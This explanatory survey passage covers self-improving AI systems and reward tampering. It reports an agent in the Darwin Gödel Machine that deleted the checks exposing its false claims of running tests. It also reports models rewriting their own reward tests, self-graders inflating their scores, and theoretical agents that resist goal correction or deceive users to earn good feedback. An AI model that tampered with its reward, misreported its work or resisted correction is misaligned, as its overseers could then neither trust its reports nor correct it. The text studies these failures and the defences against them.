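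*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) tried to train the judge directly. The same model acted as a "meta-judge", comparing pairs of its own judgments to pick the more accurate one. Over four rounds, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-adjusted win rate rose from 22.9% to 39.4%, compared with 35.5% without the meta-judge. But the meta-judge increasingly chose whichever judgment gave the higher score, from 63% of the time in the first round to 98% in the second. The judge also gave higher scores to answers of the same quality. After two rounds, its average score for answers from the original model had risen from 4.1 to over 4.7. In the last two rounds, the researchers trained the model only on answering, not judging.

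A judge that scores too generously does little harm if it still ranks answers correctly, but self-judging can also reward mistakes. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3-4B on its own verdicts about grade-school mathematics, with a format that stopped it from writing out its reasoning. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. A panel of other models from three families also accepted 55% of the wrong answers, even though all three had to agree.

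The possible damage depends on how often the model is wrong. If a is its accuracy, f is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and m is the share of right answers that it rejects, then

pass rate − accuracy = (1 − a)f − am ≤ 1 − a

When the model's accuracy is 20%, the judge can overstate it by up to 80 percentage points, and Zhou observed an overstatement of 74. When the model could write out its reasoning, its accuracy started at 84%, so the judge could overstate it by at most 16 points, and Zhou observed 9.

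Zhou's remedy makes the judge commit to its own answer before it uses the model's. This cut the share of wrong answers accepted from 72% to 1%, and using it as the training reward prevented the problem. But the judge could solve about 93% of the problems the model got wrong, so it was much more capable than the model. The remedy should help much less on problems that neither can solve, where the two may make the same mistakes, as happens with majority-vote rewards.

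In Yuan's main experiments, the instruction writer and the rubric stayed fixed. The rubric constrains the rewards only weakly, because they still depend on how the model applies it.

### SEAL: writing the training material

SEAL (Self-Adapting LLMs) lets a model control what it trains on, while an outside test determines the reward. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025), the model writes a *self-edit*, which contains training material, training settings or both. Training uses two nested loops.

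In the inner loop, the model reads something new, writes a self-edit and trains on it, which changes its parameters from θ to θ′. In the outer loop, the updated model takes a test:

r = 1 if θ′ does better on the test than θ, and 0 otherwise

The system then trains the model to write more self-edits like those that earned a reward. Zweiger and colleagues tried GRPO for this step but found it unstable, so they fine-tuned the model on its successful self-edits instead.

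In the first SEAL experiment, Qwen2.5-7B learned facts from short passages. The model wrote a list of each passage's implications, called a self-edit, trained on it, and then answered questions without seeing the passage. Only the best of five self-edits for each passage earned a reward.

| Training material | Accuracy, one passage at a time (%) | Accuracy, 200 passages together (%) |
|---|---|---|
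| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Passage only | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the untrained model's implications | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| SEAL | 47.0 | 43.8 |

In SEAL, learning to write better self-edits added 7.3 points when the model trained on single passages and 2.8 points when it trained on 200 passages. In the 200-passage test, most of the gain came from having the model write implications of the passages, even before it learned to write better ones. After two rounds of the outer loop, SEAL's self-edits outperformed material written by GPT-4.1, and later rounds added less.

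In a second experiment, a small Llama model chose its own training settings for visual puzzles from the ARC benchmark. It decided how to rotate, flip or resize the examples, how large each update should be and how long to train. After reinforcement learning, its self-edits led to the right answer 72.5% of the time, up from 20% before. The test had eight puzzles with five self-edits each, so these figures represent 29 and 8 successes out of 40. Zweiger and colleagues had picked puzzles that the model could solve with settings chosen by people, and those settings succeeded every time.

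As a SEAL model trained on one passage after another, its accuracy on the earlier ones gradually fell. The reward measures only the current passage, so it doesn't discourage overwriting what the model already knows. *STABLE* (2025) adds a gate that checks each self-edit for forgetting and, if necessary, rejects it or scales it down. SEAL is also slow because testing each self-edit requires training and evaluating a model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds.

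The test is the fixed part of SEAL, since every passage comes with questions and correct answers that the model did not write. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions while it can still see the passage. SEAL could then learn from any text, but it would lose its independent check, and the model might learn to ask questions that its self-edits happen to answer.

### DiscoRL: learning the update rule

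SEAL can adjust a few training settings, but people wrote the rule that turns its training material into parameter changes. Google DeepMind's DiscoRL learns such a rule from experience. In *disco rl*, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) replace the usual equations with a neural network called the *meta-network*. It takes an agent's actions, rewards and predictions as input, and outputs targets for the agent's action probabilities and predictions. The agent then adjusts its parameters to bring those probabilities and predictions closer to the targets.

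The meta-network starts with random parameters, so its first targets are useless. It improves by means of a *meta-gradient*, which measures how a small change to the rule would affect an agent's performance after the agent has used the rule to learn. If η stands for the rule's parameters, θ′ for the agent's parameters after an update and J for its performance, the meta-gradient is

dJ/dη = (dJ/dθ′) × (dθ′/dη)

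Suppose an agent has a single parameter θ = 1, and its performance is J = −(θ − 3)², so the best value of θ is 3. The update rule adds 4η to θ, with η = 0.1, which gives θ′ = 1.4 and J = −2.56. At that point, J rises 3.2 times as fast as θ′, and θ′ rises 4 times as fast as η, so the meta-gradient is 3.2 × 4 = 12.8. Because it is positive, η should increase. With η = 0.2, the same update would improve performance further, giving θ′ = 1.8 and J = −1.44.

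DiscoRL uses meta-gradients to train a whole network of parameters, which defines the rule its agents learn by. A large population of agents shares this meta-network. Each agent learns in its own environment, and the meta-gradient combines their results, so the rule has to work in many games.

In most reinforcement learning algorithms, people choose what the agent predicts, such as its future reward. DiscoRL's agents also make predictions with no assigned meaning, and the meta-network learns how to use them. Oh and colleagues found that these predictions carried information about upcoming large rewards and about how random the agent's choices would soon be.

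The first rule, Disco57, came from training on 57 Atari games and outperformed existing algorithms on them. It also performed well in ProcGen and DMLab-30, two sets of environments outside its training set, which is better evidence that the rule is generally useful. Oh and colleagues then added these environments to the training set to produce Disco103, and tested both rules on the survival game Crafter, the dungeon game NetHack and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The rules became stronger as the training environments grew in number and variety.

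In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) tested Disco103 in conditions far from those of its discovery. Small agents learned from simple lists of numbers for 4 million steps, whereas DiscoRL's agents had learned from images for 20 million to 200 million. Gaspard compared Disco103 with DQN, a hand-designed algorithm that DeepMind published in 2015.

| Game | Disco103, average score | DQN, average score |
|---|---|---|
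| Acrobot | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 441 | 389 |

Disco103 lost on four of the six games, including two of the four Atari games. Its training set had included image versions of all four Atari games. With only five agents per game, the small lead on Seaquest may be due to chance. The rule clearly transfers, but a much older algorithm can beat it when the agents are small and training is short.

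Disco103 also comes from environments where only one agent is learning. Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, used it to train agents alongside partners that were also learning. In a short navigation task, the team's score rose by 1.07. But when Luo and Li paired the trained agent with the untrained version of its partner, the score was 0.12 lower than before training. The team's score did not show that the agent had learned little that worked without its trained partner. With eight times as much training, Disco103 overtook MAPPO, a standard algorithm for teams, with both its usual partner and unfamiliar ones.

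People supplied DiscoRL's games and designed the procedure that computes the meta-gradient, and the rewards came from the games. Agents that use the learning rule cannot change it after it is discovered. DiscoRL is not recursive, because a better rule does not speed up the search for the next one.

Gaspard also tried replacing the human-designed games with random neural networks that generate states and rewards. The resulting rule worked better than an untrained one on the 16 generated games used to train it and on 10 other games, but it did worse than DQN on most of them. Gaspard used far less computing power than DeepMind, so the generated games may not be the cause of the weak results.

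### The Darwin Gödel Machine: rewriting the agent's code

A language-model agent consists of a model and the prompts, memory, tools and control code around it, which are together called the *scaffold*. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, note that changes to the scaffold are usually faster and easier to reverse than changes to the model's parameters. They trace self-improvement back to programs such as EURISKO, which edited its own problem-solving rules in the 1980s but relied on its user to discard the bad ones. In 2003 Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, which would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change would help.

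Such proofs are rarely available for practical software. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses a benchmark instead. It begins with one coding agent and repeatedly picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The chosen agent studies a record of its failures and edits its own code. The new version attempts a set of programming tasks and joins the archive if it still works. Much as in Go-Explore, the archive keeps weaker agents too, because a change that doesn't help at first may lead to a better agent later.

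*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that the best agent's score on a subset of SWE-bench, a set of real software faults, rose from 20.0% to 50.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the model. The original researchers reported a rise from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages. The agents gave themselves better tools for viewing and editing files, and learned to generate several solutions and choose among them. A later system reached 78.3% on a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks, but it used a different model, so we cannot tell from the scores which method of self-modification is better.

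Picking the best of many agents slightly overstates the winner's ability, but by far less than 30 points. It is less clear why the agents improved. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) points out that gains at the end of a run do not show whether each edit addressed the failure that prompted it. The agents may have diagnosed their faults, or selection on the benchmark may have kept the useful edits from among many poorly aimed ones.

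In one case, an edit defeated a check without fixing the fault. Some agents had claimed to run tests they never ran, and the researchers asked the system to correct this. The researchers checked for certain markers in the agent's records. One agent removed the code that produced the markers, although its instructions forbade this, and received a perfect score while the false claims continued. The researchers caught this because they could inspect the history of every edit.

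The model's parameters, the benchmark and the procedure for choosing agents all stayed fixed. A successor, Hyperagents, allows more of the system to change. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as one editable program containing both the agent that does the task and the agent that modifies it. The improvement procedure can therefore change from one generation to the next, according to *Do Self-Improving Vision-Language Agents Really Learn to See?* (2026).

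### The "Era of Experience" and its critics

Games and benchmarks measure only a small part of what people want from AI. In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver, who worked on AlphaZero and DiscoRL, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, argue that agents can surpass human knowledge only by learning from the consequences of their own actions. They therefore propose drawing rewards from a broad range of real-world measurements, such as exam results, energy use or a person's heart rate, rather than from a person's or a model's opinion of an answer.

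A single measurement would be a poor goal, so the proposed reward comes from a neural network that combines many measurements according to what the user wants. For someone who wants to get fitter, the network might reward a mixture of heart rate, sleep and steps taken. If the user reports feeling exhausted, that feedback adjusts the network, perhaps to give more weight to sleep. The agent optimises the measurements from day to day, and the user's satisfaction determines which ones count, so a small amount of human feedback could guide a large amount of learning.

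Silver and Sutton think this also helps with safety, because people can correct a bad reward function gradually. If an agent started making too many paperclips, signs of human concern would change its reward before it used up the world's resources. They acknowledge that agents acting alone for long periods would give people fewer chances to intervene.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that rewarding an agent for a user's satisfaction does not make it care about the user. A capable agent could earn the same reward by deceiving or pressuring people into giving good feedback. He adds that gradual correction works only if the agent behaves badly while people can still stop it. An agent that understood what would trigger a correction could behave well until nobody could correct it.

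Byrnes does not think reinforcement learning inevitably produces ruthless agents. People also learn from rewards, and he argues that innate social drives make most of them care about other people. But nobody knows how to write a reward function that makes an AI care about others, and he wants researchers to solve this before they build powerful agents of the kind Silver and Sutton describe.

Neither Silver nor Sutton appears to have published a direct reply. Their essay does contain a partial answer, that learning from the physical world takes time. A new drug still needs trials, for instance, and such delays would give people longer to notice problems. Gradual correction has also worked on a small scale, when the Darwin Gödel Machine's researchers found the disabled check. But that agent left its edit visible, and Byrnes's objection concerns agents capable enough to hide one.

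## Reward tampering: systems that could corrupt their own training signal

One of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents earned a perfect score by removing the markers that would have exposed its false claims. This was *reward tampering*, which means getting high reward by changing the process that computes or delivers it. Reward hacking, such as box surfing in hide-and-seek, leaves that process unchanged.

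Long before agents could tamper like this, researchers worked out which kinds of agent would have a reason to do so. They studied idealised agents that plan perfectly, so their results show what such an agent would gain from tampering, but not whether training produces agents that tamper.

### An agent that controls its own inputs

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau gave four imaginary agents a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent replace its observations with ones it chooses. Three of the four use it. An agent that seeks reward makes the box show the maximum reward at every step. An agent that seeks a particular goal makes the box show that it has reached the goal. An agent that scores points for predicting its next observation makes the box show a sequence it can predict perfectly.

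The fourth agent tries to rule out as many explanations of its environment as possible. Observations that it wrote itself rule out very few, so the box is of no lasting use to it. The prediction-seeking agent resembles a model trained on a confidence reward, while the fourth agent resembles one trained on a curiosity reward. But Ring and Orseau's environments are deterministic, so their argument does not cover the random noise that traps some curious agents.

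The reward-seeking agent is not sure at first that it has a box. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, the agent believes with probability P that the box exists, and it expects an average reward of r̄ without it. It will start using the box at the latest when

P > 1/(2 − r̄)

An agent that does worse at its task risks less by trying the box, so it can try with less certainty. An agent that expects a reward of 0.9 from honest work has to be 91% sure, while one that expects 0.2 has to be only 56% sure.

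In a second version, the environment can also overwrite the agent's code. Ring and Orseau argue that, in a simplified case, the reward-seeking agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is survival. The box already provides maximum reward, so the agent can lose reward only if something changes the code that operates the box.

### An agent that can rewrite its goal

The box changes what an agent sees, but an agent might also change what it wants. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, compared three agents that can do this. Each tries to maximise

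V = E[u(h₁) + γu(h₂) + γ²u(h₃) + …]

where h₁, h₂ and so on are the agent's history at successive times, u is the goal that scores each one, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later scores less weight. The agents differ in whose goal they use for u and in how they predict their own later actions:

- The *future-goal* agent scores each moment by the goal it will have by then. Everitt and colleagues call it "hedonistic".
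- The *current-goal* agent scores the whole future by the goal it has now, and foresees that a new goal would change its behaviour. They call it "realistic".
- The agent *without foresight* also uses its current goal, but assumes that it will go on acting as it does now, whatever it does to itself. They call it "ignorant".

Suppose an agent can either do a job that scores 10 under its current goal or rewrite the goal so that doing nothing scores 100. After the rewrite, it would do nothing, which scores 0 under the original goal.

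| Agent | Expected value of keeping the job | Expected value of rewriting the goal | Choice | Real value by the original goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future-goal | 10 | 100 | Rewrites | 0 |
| Current-goal | 10 | 0 | Keeps the job | 10 |
| Without foresight | 10 | 10 | Either | 10 or 0 |

The agent without foresight expects 10 from rewriting because it assumes it will still do the job afterwards. It has no incentive to change its goal, but nothing prevents it from doing so by accident.

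Everitt and colleagues proved that if a current-goal agent starts with the best policy for its goal, every policy it later adopts will also be best for that original goal. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already shown that an agent would not change its goal if it made only changes that it expected to be strict improvements. The later proof also covers agents that choose at random between equally good options. Such an agent can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code.

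The drawback of this safety is that the agent resists correction. Suppose the designers notice that they specified the wrong goal and try to change it. By the agent's present goal, accepting the change is worth 0 and refusing it is worth 10, so it refuses. For similar reasons, it may turn itself into an agent that no longer learns or explores.

The proof also covers only changes to the goal. A chess program whose goal is to win would not redefine winning, but it might alter the software that reports the result. Ring and Orseau make the same point about Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, whose proofs would not keep it from using a delusion box.

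### Designs that remove the incentive

An agent that protects its goal even from its designers is a poor solution to reward tampering because it would resist correction. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for designs that remove the incentive to tamper without creating this resistance.

They drew *causal influence diagrams*, in which arrows show what can affect what. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designers want the agent to earn reward along one path:

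action → state of the world → reward

If the agent can reach the program that computes its reward, there is a second path:

action → reward function → reward

An agent can have an incentive to influence something only if that thing lies on a causal path from the agent's actions to its reward. Such a path does not guarantee an incentive, because the agent may have nothing to gain. For instance, if the reward is already at its maximum everywhere, the agent gains nothing by changing the reward function.

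Their main example is a room where an agent can push diamonds and rocks into a goal area. Its reward is

R = a × (diamonds in the goal area) + b × (rocks in the goal area)

The designers want diamonds, so a should be 1 and b should be −1, but they have set them the wrong way round. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects both numbers. The agent can also step on two squares that flip the signs. Suppose the room contains one diamond and two rocks, and compare five designs:

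| Design | What the agent does | Reward the designers intended | Price of the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | Sets a and b to 1 and collects everything | −1 | – |
| Current reward function, foreseeing changes | Avoids the user and collects the rocks | −2 | Resists correction |
| Current reward function, ignoring changes | Neither avoids the user nor flips the signs, and collects the diamond | 1 | Does not protect its reward function from accidents, and may undo its own earlier work |
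| Learning directly what the user wants | Goes to the user first, then collects the diamond | 1 | The designers must specify how the user's feedback relates to the user's wishes |
| Reward function the user would have set | Predicts the correction and collects the diamond | 1 | May ignore a real correction that it did not predict |

The ordinary agent observes a reward of 3, although its work is worth −1 to the designers. The second and third designs score imagined futures with the current reward function, so changing a later reward function cannot directly raise the present score. It can still affect the score indirectly by changing what the agent does later. The second design accounts for this and therefore protects its reward function. The third plans as if its present self will choose every later action, so it has no incentive to change or protect its reward function.

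The third design is essentially the 2016 agent without foresight. Its indifference seemed dangerous because the agent might damage itself, but it helps when people need to correct the agent. The better design depends on whether accidents or designers' mistakes are the greater worry.

In the last two designs, the agent can still plan for corrections before they arrive, but it also has an incentive to learn more about what the user wants. Everitt and colleagues warn that the agent might interrogate the user forcefully. The fifth design bases its prediction on what the user would have done if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy, so the agent gains nothing by manipulating the real user.

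None of this stops an agent from deceiving its own sensors. To prevent that, they suggest rewarding the agent according to what it believes about the world, not what it observes. An agent that sticks a picture of a diamond on its camera doesn't believe the diamond is real, so it gets no reward. This works only if the reward function can interpret the agent's beliefs correctly and the agent's observations sometimes reveal the truth.

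Combining these designs removes both incentives under certain assumptions, including that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others could inspect the function, for example, the agent might change it to persuade them that it would cooperate. The designs also do not help with choosing a good reward, and the paper leaves practical algorithms to future work.

### Does reward become the goal?

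The agents in these models choose actions by predicting how much they will score, but a trained neural network need not work that way. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that reward strengthens the computations that led to the rewarded behaviour, and that it is not usually something the agent pursues.

Suppose people train a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. This strengthens its habits of recognising rubbish and carrying it to the bin. Later, the robot may work out that the button changes its behaviour, but it has never been rewarded for trying to reach it, so it has no obvious reason to press it. If it has come to care about tidying, it even has the current-goal agent's reason not to press it, which is that it would expect to tidy less afterwards.

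Under the standard update rule, an agent must first tamper by chance before training can strengthen the behaviour, which supports part of this argument. Whether training strengthens tampering therefore depends heavily on how likely the policy is to tamper before training begins. If each rollout has a one-in-a-million chance of tampering, there is only about a 10% chance that it will happen in 100,000 rollouts. With a one-in-a-thousand chance, it is practically certain to happen in the same number of rollouts.

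One objection is that training selects for high reward, so it should eventually produce agents that seek reward. Turner replies that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, such as putting rubbish away. He also points to evolution, which did not produce people who care only about passing on their genes. His reply is weaker when reward and the task diverge during training, as they routinely do with confidence rewards, because a policy that pursues reward then scores higher than one that pursues the task.

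Pretraining exposes language models to text about rewards, tests and graders, so they can reason about how their work will be graded as soon as reinforcement learning starts. If this reasoning raises the score, training can strengthen it. In his essay, Turner says he had not yet analysed what happens when training starts from a pretrained language model.

It is hard to tell from a model's written reasoning whether reward is its goal. Reasoning that mentions a score may reflect a goal of raising the score itself, or may only use the word to mean doing the task well. The reasoning may also be incomplete. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes evidence that models often fail to mention hints they have used, and that reinforcement learning can make them use more hints without disclosing them correspondingly more. But a model can tamper even if reward is not its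 goal, because training can turn tampering into a habit.

### Experiments with trained models

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, tested how such a habit develops. They used GRPO to train two small language models on medium and hard programming problems, and gave them permission to edit the tests that determined their reward. Nobody told the models to use it. Training went through three phases, in all five runs of each model:

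1. For about 10 steps, many rollouts rewrote the tests, but most attempts failed because the models' solutions did not pass the new tests either.
2. Until about step 25, the models mostly tried to solve the problems, with little success.
3. After that, they went back to rewriting the tests, this time successfully, and tampering took over.

The first phase shows that tampering is not always a rare accident in a pretrained model. It is weaker evidence that the models were seeking reward, because they may have been imitating programmers, who often write tests along with their code. By the third phase, reward had turned the initial behaviour, whatever its cause, into effective tampering, much as Turner's account would predict.

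The models also tampered sooner when honest solutions earned less reward. On easier problems, one of the two models never went back to tampering. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could count towards each update, tighter limits made the third phase start earlier in both models. Ring and Orseau's formula is consistent with this, although these models were not calculating the odds as their ideal agent does.

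Wu and Tang deliberately gave the models access that a well-run system would deny, as earlier stress tests had done. In 2024, Denison and colleagues trained a language model on tasks that invited increasingly serious cheating, and in rare cases it then altered its own reward. Wu and Tang also cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues of training at Anthropic as evidence that reward hacking can lead to broader misbehaviour, including deception.

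A model needs no special access to tamper with its reward if the reward is its own evaluation. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) had two models answer questions and then grade themselves from 0 to 1. In one condition, the grade was the reward. In another, the models still graded themselves, but the reward was based on the correct answer or a reference text.

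When Llama-3.1-8B's grades of its own summaries determined its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed at about 0.05. A model that received an outside reward and did not grade itself reached an accuracy of about 0.20. The gap between grade and accuracy was about 0.92 on summaries but only 0.20 on judging whether film reviews were positive, so the problem was worse where quality was harder to define. Mistral-7B also inflated its own grades in arithmetic, but it still got about 75% of the answers right.

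Separating the grade from the reward helped, but the models still did not grade themselves accurately. Llama overrated its summaries by about 0.55 even when its grades did not affect its reward, so more than half of the original gap may have been ordinary overconfidence. Africa and Ting add that a more capable model might inflate its grades for other reasons, such as to influence whether its developers release it.

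A model can also affect its reward through the examples that people judge. Developers often train a reward model on pairs of a language model's own answers, in which people or another model have marked the better answer but not why it is better. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) applied this process to a model deliberately trained so that its better answers tended to contain the word "AI".

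The share of answers containing the word "AI" rose from 19.4% to 100% with two different training methods. Yet when two answers were otherwise similar, the judge, GPT-4.1, chose the one without "AI" 79% of the time. The reward model trained on its choices did the opposite, scoring the answer with "AI" higher in 77% of similar pairs. People who repeated the judging showed the same pattern as GPT-4.1, usually choosing the answers with "AI" because those answers were better.

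Hahm and colleagues then repeated the experiment with nine worrying tendencies, including sexism, promoting particular brands and wanting to avoid shutdown. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made all nine more common. When the biased and unbiased answers were equally good, the bias did not grow. The experiments show that a model could shape its own training this way, but they don't show that any model has done so spontaneously. The danger should be greater for self-rewarding models because they write both the answers and the judgments.

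Agents that rewrite their own scaffold have much more direct access to their training signal. Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, used GPT-5.6 Luna to examine published records from five such systems. The audit flagged tampering in 63.1% of the Darwin Gödel Machine's iterations and 73.6% of those of its successor, Hyperagents. Rates for the other three systems ranged from 18.3% to 84.6%. Suspect changes often remained in the best agent's lineage.

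These figures probably overstate deliberate cheating. Wang and colleagues count any change that breaks the integrity of the process, including incomplete records and results credited to the wrong version, regardless of the agent's purpose or whether the score rises. The auditor also makes mistakes. In a test with edits planted by the researchers, it flagged 75% of the harmful ones and 6.3% of the harmless ones. At that rate, if false alarms were independent, the auditor would flag 48% of iterations that contained ten harmless edits and no harmful ones.

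### What a self-play learner can influence

In Absolute Zero and Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS), the learner cannot edit the code that computes its reward, but it can still influence the training signal through the tasks and answers it writes.

| Part of the system | What the learner can do | What limits its influence |
|---|---|---|
| Task pool | Add tasks directly | The data gate and, in SGS, targets chosen by people |
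| Data gate | Choose what to submit | Fixed rules |
| Verifier | Supply the programs or proofs to check | Python's or Lean's fixed rules |
| Guide | Supply the theorems to score | Frozen parameters |

The task pool is the part most exposed to tampering, because the proposer writes the tasks in it. Absolute Zero stores the proposer's programs in the pool and reuses them as examples and practice tasks, so they can affect later rewards. Removing this influence would mean giving up self-generated tasks.

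The proposer's reward, however, depends on how the solver does on the new task, not on how that task affects later rounds. Like the agent without foresight, the proposer is therefore not rewarded for corrupting the pool or for protecting it. When Pu and colleagues removed the gate, the pool filled with ambiguous programs and performance collapsed, without any plan to cause this.

Rewarding a model for the later effects of an update could create an incentive to tamper with the training signal. SEAL would create such an incentive if the model wrote its own test questions. Bailey and colleagues' suggestion to train the guide on which theorems soon lead to solved targets raises the same concern. This training might make the guide more useful, but the solver's results would then help determine how the guide scores later theorems.

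A frozen guide cannot change in this way, although the proposer can still learn to exploit its blind spots. People can repair the guide when they notice this, as Bailey and colleagues did by rewriting its prompt after a test run. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* notes that each repair also changes what the policy learns next, especially if the evaluator is weaker than the policy. People therefore need to check the guide again after each repair.

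Giving the evaluator a few known answers may be an easier way to protect the reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward came from a language model evaluator's answers to questions about each solution, such as whether it was correct. Accuracy rose at first, then fell sharply while the reward kept rising, because the policy had learned to make the evaluator say "yes" to wrong solutions. Giving the evaluator the true answer for 10% of the problems, or even 1%, prevented the collapse. Stopping training early also avoided it but didn't fix the evaluator's weakness. Nobody seems to have tested whether so few known answers would be enough when the learner also writes the problems.

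Wu and Tang tested a penalty based on the model's internal activity. They found a pattern of activity associated with taking shortcuts, using ordinary sentences that had nothing to do with programming. A tampering rollout showed the pattern more strongly than another rollout in about 97% of comparisons. They then changed the reward to

r′ = r − α max(z, 0)

where z is the number of standard deviations by which a rollout's shortcut score exceeds its group's average, and α is 2. A rollout with a reward of 3.5 and a z of 1.5 keeps only 0.5, while one with a below-average score keeps the full 3.5. This suppressed tampering more reliably than altering the model's activity as it wrote. They gave no bonus for unusually low scores, because the model might then have learned to hide the pattern. The penalty itself could still encourage that over a longer run.

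The simplest way to protect the verifier and the gate is to deny the learner write access to them. Wu and Tang agree that this is generally easier than monitoring the learner's internal activity. Everitt and colleagues doubt that isolating the reward process will work indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences. Their designs would remove the agent's incentive to look for one, but for language models that train by self-play, these designs are still proposals.
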